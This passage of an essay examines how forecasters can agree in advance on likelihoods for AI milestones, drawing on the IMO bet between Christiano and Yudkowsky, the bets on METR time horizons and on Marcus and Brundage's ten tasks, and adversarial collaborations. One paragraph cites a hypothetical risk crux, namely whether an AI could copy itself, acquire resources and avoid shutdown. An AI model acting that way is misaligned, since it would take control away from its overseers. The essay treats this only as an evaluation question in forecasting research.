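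The method has a serious limit, which is that two observers can get the same score and still update in opposite directions. Suppose a third observer, C, also starts at 30%, but gives the costly win a probability of 0.05 if AGI comes by 2030 and 0.207 if it doesn't. C's overall probability of the win is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.207, or about 16%, the same as A's. A and C therefore get the same score for predicting the win, but A's probability of AGI by 2030 rises to 56% and C's falls to 9%.

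The score depends only on the total, and many pairs of likelihoods produce the same total. For someone who starts at 30%, a total of 16% is compatible with every posterior from 0% to 100%.

A second costly win would hardly help us learn whether A or C is reading the results correctly. If the wins are independent once we know when AGI arrives, A would give the second one a 21% chance and C would give it 19%. We would have to test their background assumptions, for instance by checking whether companies that buy expensive wins then do badly on ordinary work. Otherwise, we would have to wait and see when AGI arrives.

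### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The fullest public attempt at anything like this came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI. In 2021 they were arguing about *takeoff*, or how fast AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt takeoff than Christiano did.

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a question that would test the difference between their views. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end of the world was close.

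Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six very hard problems for high-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

Christiano also wrote down how he would react. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so this isn't quite a forecast of AGI. His figures are enough to work out the likelihoods he must have had in mind, and what he should have concluded if no AI had won gold:

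| Hypothesis | Before | After a gold medal | After no gold medal | Probability of gold if true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 24% | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28% | 13.3% | 5.7% |

He offered these numbers as rough guesses, and the last three columns are calculated from them. They still provide his half of an advance agreement. Yudkowsky's half is missing because he gave a probability for the medal but did not say in the bet how winning or losing would change his view of takeoff.

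Christiano conceded after OpenAI and Google both announced in July 2025 that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025).

Yudkowsky earned one bit of credit under the rule he had set, because he had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. A forecaster who calls something very unlikely gets little credit when it doesn't happen. Christiano wrote that such updates are slow and that a larger set of bets would have been better.

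He had first written that observers who trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. He softened this and moved it to a footnote after a reader objected that a factor of about 1.05 would be more sensible. The objection was reasonable, because observers should update less on the two worldviews than the one bit that correctly scores the two predictions. Neither man had thought about the question for long, and Christiano said it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He also thought it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in areas that attract heavy investment, because few people had been investing in theorem proving.

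Christiano's second prediction came true. He had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years, and in 2025 both models failed on problem 6. Yudkowsky had given no number for this, so their forecasts could not be compared. But Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his view less, so by his own terms he should have finished below 40% and 50%.

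Some of the update may have been due before the contest. Christiano chose his figures in early 2022, and by 2025 he thought public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, stood at 45% at one point in 2025 before the contest. If Christiano had agreed with that estimate and nothing else had changed his mind, he should already have been at 31% for transformative AI by 2040. The medal would then have added at most 9 points, because earlier results would already have added the other 6.

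### Bets on METR's measurements

Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, made a bet more clearly connected to timelines. He bet Daniel Kokotajlo that METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, would level off before they reached eight hours. He suspected that much of the recent progress in language models was an illusion, produced by companies fitting their models too closely to benchmarks, and he thought METR's measurements were careful enough to expose this.

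When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, Wyeth said he would probably lose the bet. He conceded after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, adding that the score had surprised him even though he had been expecting to lose for a couple of months. He now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, and was changing his research and career plans accordingly. He said he and Kokotajlo had both hoped Kokotajlo would be wrong. Kokotajlo praised him for betting on his beliefs and asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly.

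This is the clearest case here of a sceptic losing a bet and moving towards short timelines. The bet worked because Wyeth had stated his background assumption beforehand. If the apparent progress came from overfitting, a measurement he trusted should have stalled, and it didn't. But neither man published likelihoods, so we can't tell how far the result should have moved him. Wyeth said METR's figures weren't the main reason he changed his mind, and he has acknowledged that he may be updating too far.

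The bet's terms could have led to a dispute if the result had been closer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that nobody knows exactly how long the test tasks take people. One way of correcting for this would cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. To stay above eight hours, a measured horizon would have to exceed 11.4 hours before a 30% cut, or 20 hours before a 60% cut. Anyone who makes a similar bet should specify the success rate, the tasks and the statistical method.

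A dated forecast can be useful even when nobody takes the other side. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher revisits predictions recorded on 14 January for the whole of 2026. At the time, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. A month later, the researcher already considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Without the record, the researcher could easily have misremembered expecting something closer to what happened.

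### Ten tasks and a threshold

On 30 December 2024, ten days after OpenAI announced o3, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on a bet about ten tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists four that ordinary adults can do, two that need an expert and four at the limit of human ability. They range from following the plot of a new film to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't.

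A panel of judges will have broad discretion. The systems may be somewhat tailored to a task, but only at a modest cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work per task. The bet is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide. Early in 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That forecast is old, and new models have been released since.

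The terms of the bet indicate that Brundage was very confident, but readers can infer almost nothing from them about Marcus's beliefs. A bettor who cared only about money would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to accept Brundage's side, but could accept Marcus's side while giving AI a 90% chance of success. The two men added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the terms. The terms are also weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they look, because both men promised to donate their own stake whoever won, and only the choice of charity depends on the result.

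Marcus and Brundage agreed beforehand that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the generality in "artificial general intelligence", but they didn't say what to conclude from seven. Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage would lose the bet if an AI could do only the other seven. Such an AI could still write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert and learn the basics of almost any video game within hours, and many people would shorten their timelines after seeing it.

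Observers could agree in advance on likelihoods for each range of scores on the same tasks, so that a rise from three to seven could count as evidence. *2025 in AI predictions* records a smaller prediction of this kind by Marcus, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

A prediction about ARC-AGI-2 had a similar weakness. In 2025, when the released o3 had scored about 3%, an author on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that they wouldn't be surprised if the best score was still below 60% on 1 January 2026. They chose 60% because it was the average for individual people. The best score on that date was 54%, only six points below the threshold, and the author later noted that they had been right.

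"I wouldn't be surprised" doesn't give a probability, and the threshold treats 3% and 59% as the same outcome. The author had argued that slow or no progress on problems like these was strong evidence against AGI in the very near term, and had recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best available measure of progress towards AGI. By conservation of expected evidence, if a flat score would have counted against short timelines, a jump from 3% to 54% within the year should have counted for them. After the deadline, the author put more weight on whether AI could do economically valuable work. That may well be a better test, and the author had always said that a human-level score wouldn't prove AGI. But by then it was too late to use the prediction to work out how much the jump should have changed their mind.

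### When opponents design the test together

All of these bets involved one or two people. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something similar with groups, focusing more on the danger from AI than on its timing. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's mind.

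In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

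The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change a group's view of the main dispute. One candidate was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project. Even one of the best cruxes was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

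Part of the dispute was about timing. The two groups differed by a factor of more than 100 on extinction-level risk this century. When the institute asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, their medians were fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. These answers don't show when either group expected AGI, and two people with the same timeline can disagree completely about whether AGI would be dangerous.

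A crux can matter a great deal and still be expected to close little of a gap if the result that would have a large effect is unlikely. In his bet, Christiano gave an 8% chance of a result that would raise one of his forecasts by 15 points and a 92% chance of a result that should lower it by 1.3. Weighted by probability, the average size of the change is 2.4 points. A question with an even chance of moving his forecast up or down by only 5 points would have been about twice as informative by this measure.

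The institute's *conditional trees* are a method for finding better questions. Experts start with the distant event they care about and name nearer events that would change its probability. They then suppose one of these nearer events has happened and name further events that would matter in that case, so the questions branch. Forecasters estimate how probable each event is and what they would believe if it happened. The institute can then rank the questions by how much they are expected to change people's minds.

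In a dispute over whether AGI will arrive by 2030, the first question might be whether any model will get a cheap, clean win on a new benchmark within a year. If one does, the next might be whether the same model can do a month of ordinary office work, since the sceptic would doubt that the skill carries over. If none does, a better follow-up is whether any model won at high cost. To settle a dispute, a question must also be likely to bring the parties' forecasts closer together. If the answer lowers both forecasts by 10 points, the parties have learned something but still disagree by as much as before.

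### What happened with two theories of consciousness

Things can go wrong even with careful preparation, as a large adversarial test of two rival theories of consciousness shows. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both theories, published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how far the parts of a system form a unified whole. Its supporters expected the back of the brain to show sustained synchronised activity for as long as a person was looking at an image. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Its supporters expected a burst of activity in frontal areas when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

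The teams registered these predictions before collecting the data. The results matched some of each theory's predictions and contradicted others. The researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain, and mostly did not find the second burst. Neither camp abandoned its theory, and the two still disagreed about how much each failure mattered.

The registered predictions stated what each theory implied, but not how much confidence the theory should lose if the prediction failed. A supporter could therefore accept the data and blame an assumption about where or how the signal would show up. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial project, describes why this is common. When researchers want every theory to make a prediction about the same experiment, some theories need auxiliary hypotheses to produce one, so their supporters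 have little confidence in that prediction. The search for a shared test can also lead to experiments on matters peripheral to the theories.

Likelihoods also depend on auxiliary assumptions, but they can show how weak a prediction is. If the sceptic gives an outcome a probability of 0.25 under both hypotheses, everyone can see in advance that this outcome won't change the sceptic's mind, and they can look for a better test before spending money on this one.

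Researchers who have taken part in adversarial collaborations often don't report a clear change of mind. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's intuition holds. A and B could learn something similar about costly wins, for example that expensive scores soon become cheap on puzzles but stay expensive in research.

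### Where advance agreements fail

Results often have features that nobody listed in advance. An agreement written before December 2024 would have covered o3's score and perhaps its cost, but probably not the 300 practice puzzles. One written before Astra might have left the judge with two scores from two harnesses and no rule for choosing between them. The parties can add a row for results that fit none of the others and give it a probability, so that they at least have to state how often they expect to be surprised.

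The parties can also try writing new likelihoods for the possible scores after they learn the test conditions but before they see the real score. Someone outside the dispute could describe those conditions, including the harness, the budget and what the company disclosed about training. This is practical for a small panel that sees results early, but not for people who follow the news. An observer who already knows the score can at least try to name a score that, under the same conditions, would have shifted their view in the opposite direction.

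Disputes over what would settle a forecast are more tedious but easier to prevent. Months before the 2025 Olympiad, traders in the Manifold market argued over whether a model could settle the question by solving the 2024 problems, which it might have seen in training. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest. Christiano answered that only the 2025 contest would count by then, and said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if companies could have attempted that contest's problems until the end of the year.

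He later posted detailed rules in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. Its makers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems, or run a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If it was still unclear whether the answers deserved a gold medal, he would resolve the question to his own probability that they did, so a doubtful case could count as, say, 70% of a win.

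These rules proved useful. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's answers, but OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that a contestant's result can change completely with more time, better tools or the freedom to submit only the best of several attempts, and said he wouldn't comment on self-reported results from companies that hadn't disclosed their methods in advance. His warning is a good reason not to compare the two models with each other or with the students. The bet could still be settled, because Christiano had already said what he would accept and from whom.

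The hardest problem to fix is an outcome that turns out to be uninformative. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the AI gold medals revealed little about progress because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any AI had solved. In May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a US contest problem rated harder than any of the five. The medals did show that the new models were reliable, since each had to submit a single proof per problem and made no logical errors in the five.

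Christiano's planned update and Epoch's muted reaction are compatible, because he was comparing the medal with what he knew in early 2022 and Epoch was comparing it with what AI could do two months earlier. But anyone who had made an agreement in June 2025 with the medal as the outcome would have learned little from it. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* warned before the contest that any sign of creativity would not come from the colour of the medal. It would have been better to define the outcomes by the hardest problem solved, using difficulty ratings by a coach of the US team. The parties could have given likelihoods for those outcomes and let the judge declare the test uninformative if the contest contained no problems of suitable difficulty.

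An outcome that is already weak evidence becomes even less useful after a long delay. When the Olympiad bet resolved, more than three years after Christiano had published the terms, one reader admitted to having lost track of the views behind the disagreement. It would help to choose questions that resolve sooner and to write the assumption next to each likelihood. If a sceptic writes "0.10, because a method that leads to AGI should be cheap from the start", a reader can check that reason against later prices even if people have forgotten the benchmark.
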